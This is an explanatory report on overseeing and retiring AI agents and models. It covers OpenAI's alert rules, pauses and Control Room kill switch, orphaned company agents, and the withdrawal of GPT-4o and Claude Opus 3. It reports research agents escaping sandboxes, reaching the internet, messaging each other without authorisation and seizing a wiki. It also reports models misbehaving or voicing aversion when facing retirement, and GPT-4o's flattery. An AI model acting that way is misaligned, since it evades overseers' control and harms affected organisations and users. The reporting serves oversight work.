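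These two episodes show that a clean-up is harder than it sounds. If OpenAI had deleted the research model on 14 July, the stored material would still have been there for the next model. Ding and colleagues had found no figures on how often such recoveries succeed. The rebuild of 6 July is one case, and it lasted less than two days.

### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure whether an alert is real. After the most severe alerts, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring system aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of finding a problem, so a run should stop within about an hour of the finding. The replay of the July records raised an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in, so the new rule would have left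 plenty of time to stop the run.

Under the new rule, a test stops unless somebody can show that the alert is safe to dismiss. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The on-call staff had established that the alert was real. If it had also counted as severe, the new rule would have given them reason to pause the test without first understanding what the agents were trying to achieve.

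Much depends on which alerts count as severe. OpenAI plans to define this, and wants to include unauthorised communication between agents. Staff may also tire of interrupting expensive work for false alarms and dismiss alerts more readily over the months, much as Anthropic's testers grew less careful during a session. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond.

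A team like the one in late May can now also report its observations through a scheme that OpenAI announced in September. Any employee can use it to tell the safety and alignment teams about suspected misbehaviour by a model. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. One of the first six cases it published concerned the message board that agents had used during training.

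ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI conceded its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Criticism of OpenAI's disclosures had grown after Reuters revealed that the company's agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring, and that company officials had known and decided not to disclose it. OpenAI replied, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, that the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. That is a weak reason for silence, because the responders in July had also needed to hear about behaviour that colleagues had already seen.

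### Two pauses and a central switch

After the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Before work could resume, staff had to check each project against new security requirements, which took a great deal of engineering time.

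The September incident led to a second pause in training. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet and communicate with each other. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this on 23 October. By then it had been reviewing its agents' past activity for about three months and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, The Straits Times reported.

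This restart was more careful than the one on 7 July, when the responders closed a known route and carried on. In September OpenAI assumed there were other routes, used agents to look for them, and barred the models from the internet when training resumed. But OpenAI alone decided when the work was good enough, and the public heard about the restart three weeks later.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. A researcher who starts a job gets an ID for it, and any job that uses a model as an agent needs an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone orders a job to stop, it stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If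 Control Room fails, every request is refused.

This helps staff find running copies. In July, they had to find each use of the model and stop it. With Control Room, a job must provide an identity before it can use a model, so whatever was using the low-traffic checkpoint would presumably have appeared on a list. Control Room only covers software that requests permission. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually checks for models that people have started outside the system.

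Thirty-five seconds is much shorter than five and a half hours, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. Most of the delay in June and July came before that decision. Thirty-five seconds is also nearly four times as long as the PocketOS agent took to delete a database, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the interval to zero. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the switch or had false alarms.

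By December 2026 OpenAI was relying on several safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes combining research sandboxes with tests of a model's behaviour and close monitoring when employees use it. Control Room cuts a job off from the model, but CIOL points out that the rest of the job's software may keep running. Any files, accounts or messages the job's agents have already created also remain until someone finds them.

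## Company agents nobody claims: registers, handover and retirement

OpenAI needed ten days to find every running copy of one model. An ordinary company may have hundreds of small agents that employees built for themselves in the project tracker, customer database or chat program, and usually nobody is looking for them. Some become orphaned agents, which are still enabled or have access even though no person or team is responsible for them.

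In October 2026 Arrakis Security published an analysis covering 12 weeks and thousands of agents in its customers' live systems. About 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44 per cent had not run for 180 days, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*.

Companies also have trouble supervising the agents they do use. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports on a Salt Labs survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals. Only 12.5 per cent said they could consistently trace an agent's full path, from the first instruction to the outcome, and only 17.5 per cent could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly. Most of the others could still stop one by hand or by taking the application offline, but only if somebody noticed the problem.

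### How far to trust the figures

Arrakis and Salt both sell security products, so they benefit from alarming numbers, and Arrakis's customers are not a random sample of companies. Some of the idle agents are meant to run only once a quarter.

Quarterly schedules cannot explain most of the result. If every agent ran once every 91 days, on any given date about a third would have gone at least 60 days without a run, and none would have gone 180. Some of the 44 per cent could be agents that run once a year or experiments that never ran.

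A count of idle agents can include some that have owners and miss orphans that are still running. The wholesaler's purchasing agent ran every night, so Arrakis would have counted it as active. The figures therefore show how much unused access companies leave in place, but give only a rough indication of how many agents have no owner.

Nobody independent of vendors appears to have published a count of idle or ownerless agents. The closest source is a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. When an agent did something unwanted, 15 per cent did not know who was responsible, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). The security company Aembit sponsored the survey, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*. Semperis, another vendor, polled 1,100 organisations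 and found that 65 per cent fully registered their AI identities in a formal system, while 6 per cent did not track them at all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Organizations Now Use AI Agents for Sensitive Security Tasks*.

Several vendors agree about the problem, but they all sell remedies for it, so their agreement is weak evidence of its size. But Arrakis counted runs instead of asking for opinions. Even if the share of idle agents were twice as high among its customers as at other companies, more than a third of enabled agents at those other companies would still be idle.

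### How an agent loses its owner

Suppose a sales manager spends an afternoon building an agent in the customer database. The agent works through her login, so it can reach whatever she can. Nudge Security, which monitors the AI tools companies use, found that such agents are common. Among its customers with at least one agent, the median had seven, and the agents ran on 15 platforms, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026). The logs often contain only the employee's name, so it is hard to tell her actions from her agent's.

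If an agent's owner moves to another department, the agent may keep the access she had in the old one. If she leaves and IT closes her account, an agent that uses her login may break, which at least draws attention to it. An agent that has its own key or uses a service account shared with other programs keeps running. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 43 per cent of organisations used shared or generic accounts for their agents.

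An agent can also lose its owner when its project ends, even if nobody leaves the company. A survey by Cequence Security and the research firm EMA found that companies had dropped or indefinitely paused 31 per cent of their agent pilots. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) adds that "many" of these pilots left working credentials behind, but gives no number.

The credentials stay valid because nothing cancels them. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports on a survey of IT and security leaders by the security company Delinea. In the survey, 99.7 per cent had a formal policy on the data that AI agents could use, but 42 per cent had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ended. Arrakis found that 19 per cent of agents used keys that never expire.

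An agent's triggers also stay open. Many agents start when a message arrives at a web address called a webhook. If the agent cannot check who sent the message, anyone who learns the address may be able to start it. Outsiders could start about a quarter of Arrakis's dormant agents this way. In a company with 1,000 enabled agents that matched these averages, about 760 would be dormant, and an outsider could start roughly 190 of those.

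Other systems come to depend on what the agent produces. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an article written at the compliance software company Sprinto, gives the example of an agent that updates a customer record, which a renewal system reads every Monday. If someone deletes the agent, the renewal system keeps working, and some weeks later it sends a customer a quote based on old information. Nobody planned this dependency, and the possibility of others like it makes people reluctant to delete an agent they don't recognise, much as programmers are reluctant to delete dead code.

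For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners at companies that were rapidly adopting agents. The practitioners were "terrified" of agents that keep giving themselves tasks and have no clear human owner to stop them. They also worried about inherited permissions. One healthcare practitioner pointed out that if a colleague with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it, the people who use it can see those records too.

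Elsayed and Jones work at Credo AI, which sells governance software, and ten interviews can show what people fear but not how often it happens. The fear of agents that never stop has some support from Shapira and colleagues' laboratory, where agents started background jobs with no end condition. Arrakis's data suggest that a more common kind of neglected agent does nothing for months but keeps its credentials. An off switch doesn't help much with such an agent, because somebody still has to find it and revoke its access.

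### Retiring an agent step by step

Deleting an agent from a dashboard may leave its access and scheduled work in place. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks improper offboarding as the top risk for accounts that belong to software rather than people, according to the Sprinto article.

Retirement begins with finding out what depends on the agent. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* reports that Guy Bourgault of the technology services company Concentrix recommends reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity and mapping its connections. A 60-day review would find an empty log for three-quarters of the agents in Arrakis's data, and it could miss the activity of an agent that produces a quarterly report. The review should cover at least one full cycle of the agent's slowest schedule and include the systems that read the agent's output, since the agent's log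 may not record them.

If the records are poor, the team can suspend the agent for a full cycle and see who complains. This is crude, and Bourgault warns against shutting down an agent just to see what happens. But he also advises companies to deactivate an agent without fully removing it, so that they can restore it. If the team has kept everything the agent needs, it can do this quickly.

Someone then has to settle the unfinished work. Jobs may still be on the agent's schedule, and other agents may be partway through tasks it started. The Sprinto article suggests sorting this work by whether anyone can undo it. A half-written draft can be deleted, but a person needs to follow up a payment the agent has already sent for processing. At the wholesaler, this step would have uncovered the orders the agent was holding until Marta confirmed them.

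The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials. This is difficult if the agent shares a token with other programs, because they would lose access too. Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket told IT Brew that each agent should have a unique key. Companies also have to remove settings that make one system trust another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity altogether, because a revoked agent may still have a registration and trusted connections that someone could reactivate.

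The company must also keep the records it needs to explain past decisions. The Sprinto article describes a hypothetical agent that helped decide loan applications for 18 months before a newer model replaced it. Two years later, a rejected customer's lawyer asks for the reasons. The lender can't answer from a copy of the agent's final settings, because the agent's instructions may have changed several times. It needs to know which model and instructions the agent used on the day it rejected her, what data it saw and what policy applied.

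The practitioners who spoke to IT Brew disagreed about how much of a retired agent to keep. Bourgault would archive its prompts and source material. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight described a clean-up after which it is almost as if the agent had never existed. They have different risks in mind, and a company can address both by deleting what lets the agent act, such as keys and triggers, and keeping what explains its actions. Stored customer data needs a separate decision, because the company may have to keep some of it for an audit and delete the rest. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes marking an agent's identity as registered, active, suspended or retired, which would let a company retire an agent and keep its history.

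Finally, the team has to test that the agent's access has ended. The Sprinto article recommends recording when someone disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the team disabled the agent on 1 June and something used its account to change a customer record on 14 July, some form of access still works. This comparison works only if the agent had its own identity, because another program could have made the change through a shared account. The team can also try the old key to confirm that every system refuses it, and should check again after the agent's next scheduled run would have taken place.

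### What a register entry has to hold

Nobody can follow these steps for an agent they don't know about. Almost all of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees agreed that a company needs an inventory of its agents before it can explain what they do. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a register that lists each agent's owner, purpose, start date, permissions, connected systems and next review date.

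That list should also have a field for who may stop the agent. OpenAI's on-call staff apparently lacked clear authority to do this in June 2026. The person with that authority should be easy to reach whenever the agent runs, and the owner may be asleep if it runs overnight.

A register can have every field filled in and still be useless. These invented entries for the wholesaler's purchasing agent show the difference.

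| Field | An entry that helps nobody | An entry that someone could use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Purchasing | The team leader, by name, and a named deputy |
| Purpose | Stock automation | Reorders packing goods and chases late deliveries |
| Permissions | Service account | Reads the stock database, changes reorder quantities and emails suppliers, through an account that no other program uses |
| Connected systems | (blank) | The forecasting program reads the reorder quantities |
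| Review date | Annual | 1 September; the owner reads the notes file and deletes what has lapsed |
| Who may stop it | IT | The team leader or the engineer on call, without asking anyone; last tried on 3 May |

Software can enforce some of this. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID requires every agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions about its life, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). It also logs the agent's actions under the agent's own identity, which distinguishes them from the employee's. But an agent built inside another company's project tracker, with its creator's login, may never get an Entra identity, so the rule would not apply. *AI Identity* (2026) surveyed products of this kind and found none that covered all three of an agent's registration, its permissions while running and accountability for its behaviour.

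A register that people fill in by hand also goes out of date. Elsayed and Jones suggest generating each agent's record from the platforms where it runs. That would keep the permissions current, but platform data cannot show whether the agent's purpose is still worthwhile or whether its owner remembers it.

### Permission that runs out

Many agents run when nobody is present to approve their actions, so teams usually give them a key that works at any time. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) instead proposes standing delegation, which separates long-term authorisation from permission to act.

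The owner signs a long-term authorisation that names the agent, limits what it may do, sets how often it runs and has a fixed end date. The agent cannot change anything with this authorisation alone. Before each run, a separate service checks that the authorisation is still valid, looks up the owner's current rules and issues a short-lived permission for that run only. Any changes to the rules since the last run therefore apply automatically. If the owner has withdrawn the authorisation or let it expire, the agent gets no permission.

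Suppose Marta had signed a 90-day authorisation for the purchasing agent in early February. Every night at two, the service would have issued a permission lasting perhaps half an hour. She left in March, and the permissions would have stopped in early May. The purchasing team would then have had to decide whether to keep the agent, and whoever renewed the authorisation would have had a reason to read the notes file.

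Expiring authorisation also deals with the quarterly agent, which is hard to classify by counting runs. An agent that has been quiet for 80 days but whose authorisation was recently renewed is presumably still wanted. If nobody renews the authorisation, access ends by default and the company doesn't need to find out why, whereas a permanent key would let the agent continue.

Stopping agents by default can also cause failures. Letting the agent's permission expire would have broken the renewal system in the Sprinto article just as deleting the agent would have. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports on a 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American companies. One network administrator in the survey described a major outage that happened because an agent was using an expired credential and nobody knew. Warnings should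 therefore go out weeks before an authorisation expires, to the owner, the deputy and the people who run any system that depends on the agent.

Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results. Their design would work only if the agent could not act without passing through the checking service, so it would not restrain an agent that also has a permanent key in its settings. Companies would have to find and replace those keys first.

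### What the rules ask

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal requirements that bear on these problems, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In the table, a provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one. A company that builds an agent for itself can be both.

| Rule | What it asks | Is it binding? |
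|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system and interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Yes, for high-risk systems |
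| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers must give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, suspend use if a serious risk appears, and keep the logs they control for at least six months | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Limit agents' access, give them identities, define who is responsible, require human approval at important points and check that it still works | No |
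| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Keep an inventory of AI systems and have a procedure for retiring them safely | No |

The four articles were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as employment, education and credit assessment, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

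Article 111 also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. An agent that nobody has touched for years can therefore stay exempt. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030.

The lawyer's question came two years after the lender's agent had rejected the applicant, so six months of logs would not have helped the lender answer it. Other laws may require a lender to keep records for longer, and the AI Act allows this. But a company that deletes everything after the Act's minimum period may be unable to explain many of its decisions. The Act wouldn't require the wholesaler to keep logs for even six months, because ordering packing tape is not a high-risk use.

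Singapore's framework covers a wider range of agents but is only advisory. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to divide responsibilities clearly, including with outside suppliers, and accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent. The law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the update of 20 May 2026, which added new advice and case studies.

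In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the American standards agency, asked for comments on a concept paper about how companies should identify software and AI agents and authorise their actions. The paper imposes no duties, but companies often follow NIST's voluntary guidance, and customers can require it in contracts.

None of these rules assigns a new owner to an abandoned agent, and the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't do so for abandoned software either. Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest, because it requires a deployer to choose people with the authority to oversee the system.

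### When the owner is only a name

An owner's name in a register can be a formality. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a certificate about controls that nobody had examined properly, and a manager can approve a list of agents in the same way. In Cequence and EMA's survey, 94 per cent of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent limited agents to that access.

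A register can also name the wrong person. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system that links each agent to a verified person or organisation. That identity stays hidden unless the authorities obtain it from two separate agencies. Several of these researchers work for bodies that built or run the system. They acknowledge that tracing an agent to a person does not prove that this person is responsible, because someone else may be using them as a front. Similarly, a company might list a junior employee as the owner of 40 agents only because the register requires a name. That employee has little control over the agents and could become another case of Elish's moral crumple zone.

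People also disagree about who should be accountable for an agent. When 1Password asked who is held accountable if an agent causes harm, the answers varied widely, and 65 per cent of respondents thought it should be somebody else. Five per cent said the agent itself is accountable, and filling in the owner field changes very little at a company where people believe that.

Comparing agents to employees may make supervision worse. The Sprinto article treats retiring an agent as offboarding a worker, which is a useful way to remember the steps. But *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) cites research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, which found that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors in work attributed to an "AI employee" than in work attributed to a chatbot. Ferrazzi and Smith conclude that companies can keep the language of teammates if they add clear standards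 and make humans responsible for the result. It would be simpler to use the offboarding checklist without describing agents as employees or teammates.

None of these surveys compares companies that name an owner for each agent with companies that don't, so the case for naming owners rests on reasoning and on accidents like those at Knight and OpenAI. To make the name more than a formality, companies should make someone an agent's owner only if that person agrees, and they should be free to refuse. The owner should stop and restart the agent at least once a year to prove they have the access. They also need enough time for the work. Spending half an hour a quarter on each of 40 agents takes 20 hours a quarter, and a company that won't pay for those hours should have fewer agents.

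Renewing an agent's authorisation should require some evidence that its owner has checked on it, such as a note on something it did in the past month, because people soon learn to click "renew" without looking. Before an employee leaves, their manager should transfer or suspend every agent in their name. If nobody accepts an agent by the time its authorisation runs out, the company should treat that as a decision to retire it and begin looking for what depends on it.

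## Retiring a model people rely on: GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3

Few people would miss most of the idle agents that Arrakis counted, but many relied on GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. When OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, thousands of users protested within hours, and the company brought it back within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Anthropic had retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, after promising to keep its models' weights and to interview each model before retiring it.

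OpenAI owned GPT-4o and was entitled to withdraw it, but so many users relied on the model that the first withdrawal failed.

### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original. GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. At the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

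On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. Newer models let users adjust the tone, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

Even 0.1 per cent of 100 million people is 100,000. Only paying subscribers could ordinarily choose GPT-4o, so if OpenAI counted all users, the share among people who had the choice was higher. Subscribers also had to select it each time or change a setting, and most people leave defaults alone. The figure shows that few people used the model, but it does not measure how much those people relied on it.

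OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, although it had reason to worry. In April 2025 it had reversed an update that made the model too flattering, and it later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. A member of its technical staff who posts as roon wrote in November 2025, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

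It is odd that subscribers could use GPT-4o for another six months if OpenAI thought that relying on it was harmful. As a partial remedy, from September 2025 ChatGPT could pass a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This removed GPT-4o from the conversations that worried OpenAI most, but users attached to the model valued those same conversations. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes complaints that the switch interrupted established conversations.

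### What users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 English-language posts made under a protest hashtag over nine days in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One user said that losing a "partner" in a creative business without notice was a huge blow. Another wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post in protest are unlikely to be typical users.

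Among posts that complained of losing the choice of model, 27.7 per cent also made demands about rights or consent, compared with 14.9 per cent of the rest. Expressions of grief and friendship were not clearly more common in those posts. So some of the anger was probably about how OpenAI acted, and the company could have avoided it by offering both models for a while.

Wu followed the hashtag for eight months and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 28 per cent said no other model was an adequate substitute. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* treats the campaign as grief over an attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Grief clearly explains much of the campaign, but both sets of posts also include practical complaints that a company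 could check.

The demands in Wu's posts are more useful to a company that is planning a retirement.

| Demand | Share of the 27,560 posts that made one |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 46% |
| Continued or restored access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, or a way to run the model independently | 3.5% |
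| Compensation or another remedy for losses | 1% |

A post could make several demands. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far tested only how it sorted the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

A change can upset people without harming them. Do and colleagues looked for signs of distress in about 7 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 disruptions of AI companions, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after. On average, anxious, stressed and suicidal language all increased when a disruption began. The odds of anxious language rose by about 10 per cent, so a community with 50 anxious posts in every thousand would have had about 55. Lonely language increased much more when the company had offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old model.

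These are averages over many products, with no separate result for GPT-4o. Software classified the language, nobody examined the people who wrote it, and other events at the time may have contributed. The increase in suicidal language is less certain than the increase in anxious language. Still, the results give companies a good reason to plan for distress. Do and colleagues found that 22 of the 30 disruptions they catalogued came with no practical help.

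### Anthropic's two promises

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published on 4 November, contains two promises:

- Anthropic will keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models that it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.
- When it retires a model, it will interview the model about its development and use, record any preferences about future models, and keep the transcripts with a report.

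Anthropic did not promise to act on those preferences. It reasoned that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, and, "most speculatively", that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. It also hoped that gentler retirements would reduce the misconduct some models had shown in tests when facing replacement.

A trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced fairly neutral answers about its retirement and two requests: a standard procedure for the interviews, and more help for users who had become attached to a model. Anthropic wrote a procedure and published a page of advice for users. The second request was sensible whether or not Sonnet 3.6 has preferences, because users do become attached to models, as some did to GPT-4o.

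Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers. In its interview, the model described itself as "at peace" with its retirement and expressed an interest in sharing its writing outside conversations with users, and Anthropic suggested a blog. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* promised weekly essays for at least three months. Staff would review each essay and post it unedited, and would seldom veto one.

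| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Access in the company's chat service after retirement | None, except in some business and education customers' custom chatbots until 3 April 2026 | All paying subscribers |
| Access for outside developers | OpenAI announced no immediate change, but removed one version four days later | On request |
| Weights | The retirement announcement does not mention them | Kept for at least the company's lifetime |
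| What the company had the model write | A eulogy for a product launch | Interview answers and a series of essays |

Anthropic did not commit to similar access for every later model. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, the automation company Make warned its customers that Anthropic would withdraw Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from developers on 15 June 2026, and that requests to either model would then return an error. In late November 2026, Anthropic still said in its developer documentation that it hoped to make past models publicly available again, but it gave no date.

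Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, welcomed the commitments in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. He said they went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs, but he also wanted some form of access. OpenAI later kept the weights of the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but it kept them as evidence, in restricted storage.

### What a copy of the weights preserves

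A company that keeps a model's weights can run the same model years later, given suitable software and computers. If it deletes every copy, it would have to train a new model, which would almost certainly differ from the original even with the same data and methods. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days in August 2025 because it had kept the weights when it withdrew the service.

A user's experience depends on more than the model's weights. ChatGPT adds its own instructions to each conversation, can remember facts about the user, and applies safety checks. The switching that began in September 2025 changed what GPT-4o's users received, though it may not have changed the weights. If OpenAI ran GPT-4o again in ten years, the user who lost Rui would also need the old conversations and whatever ChatGPT had remembered from them.

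The name "GPT-4o" also covered several versions, because OpenAI kept updating the model in ChatGPT. Developers could use the current version under the name chatgpt-4o-latest until OpenAI removed it on 17 February 2026. Wu found that the newest fixed version still available was from November 2024. Developers could therefore still use a version of GPT-4o, but not the later one that ChatGPT users had campaigned to keep. A company that promises to preserve a model needs to specify which versions it will preserve.

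Only those who hold a retired model's weights can bring it back. For users who have lost access to a preserved model, daily life is much the same as if the company had deleted it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which examined discussions in five online communities of companion users, found that people's reactions depended partly on whether they thought the loss was permanent. Knowing that a copy exists might comfort them, or it might keep them waiting for a return that nobody has promised.

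Among the posts in Wu's study that made demands, only 3.5 per cent therefore asked for what Anthropic's first promise covers. Keeping Opus 3 available to subscribers was much closer to what GPT-4o's users wanted, but Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

### What a company owes its users

A company that gives a model a warm, agreeable manner and charges for access can expect some people to build part of their lives around it. Lai argues that such a company cannot treat retiring the model as purely a technical replacement. A doctor may close a practice, but we expect the doctor to tell patients beforehand and help them move their records. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be reasonable notice, a way to export conversations and a period when both models are available. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that few norms require companies to do anything like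 this.

Dependence on a flattering chatbot may itself be harmful, which is a good reason to end the service but a poor reason to end it overnight, because the people who depend on it most are likely to suffer most from a sudden loss. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were more attached.

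Users' dependence on a model should usually affect how a company withdraws it, and only rarely whether it does. Users of a model that is merely old can reasonably ask for months of notice, but if a model is encouraging people to hurt themselves, even a week may be too long, and the company should focus on helping users after the withdrawal. DynamoDB's engineers could pause their automation because the last addresses it had set stayed in use, whereas people who rely on a companion model have nothing comparable to fall back on when it stops answering.

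A duty to keep a model running indefinitely would be much more demanding than a duty to store its weights. Anthropic says the cost of public access rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's weights take up two terabytes, storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, and the model needs 16 specialised chips to run, at $2 an hour each. Storing three copies of the weights would cost $1,800 a year. Keeping the chips ready all year would cost about $280,000 even if nobody used the model, and ten such models would cost ten times as much.

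Anthropic has not published its costs, and proportional growth in costs doesn't by itself show that it can't afford to keep one more model. Readers disagreed about this in the comments on Mowshowitz's post. One proposed restarting old models from time to time. Another expected this to cost nearly as much as running them continuously, but someone replied that most of the expense comes from serving millions of users, so an occasional run would take very little computing. Someone also pointed out that OpenAI offers developers about a hundred models.

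The proposal for occasional runs is probably right about computing, since a company could borrow the chips for a day. But engineers would still have to keep old software working on new machines. An occasional run would help researchers but not someone who talks to a model every evening.

### If a model has interests

The argument from precaution is that if there is some chance a model has interests, and a company can protect them cheaply, it should. This doesn't require believing that models have feelings. The argument works well for storage, which is cheap and lets the company do more later if the evidence improves, but it is weaker for more expensive measures. It is also unclear whether a stored file would satisfy any interest a model has, because the model isn't running.

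Sceptics reply that Anthropic is mistaking text for feeling, because a language model trained on human writing will produce human-sounding thoughts about endings when somebody asks for them. The Decoder made this complaint in its headline about the Opus 3 blog, accusing Anthropic of being unable to stop humanising its models. Anthropic's best answer is that users and researchers benefit from preservation even if models feel nothing. That justifies keeping the weights, but it is a weaker reason for the interviews and the essays.

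Anthropic concedes that interviews are an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences, since the setting and the model's trust in the company can bias its answers. A deeper problem is that Anthropic also trained the model it interviews. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement, and that retiring them is therefore disrespectful. Newer models express much less aversion, and Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company.

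A sceptic would say that Anthropic's training changed only what the models write. Both explanations fit the same transcripts, so calm or anguished answers are weak evidence of whether a model is content or suffering. The interviews may still be worth the small effort, but Anthropic should be slow to treat calm answers as consent.

Publishing a retired model's essays on a blog risks leading readers to think of it as a retired person, and OpenAI already had to deal with users who regarded GPT-4o as a friend. Anthropic could reply that it states its uncertainty openly and that the essays do not speak for the company, but readers who are already attached to a model may not take that in.

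### Marketing and the readiness to stop

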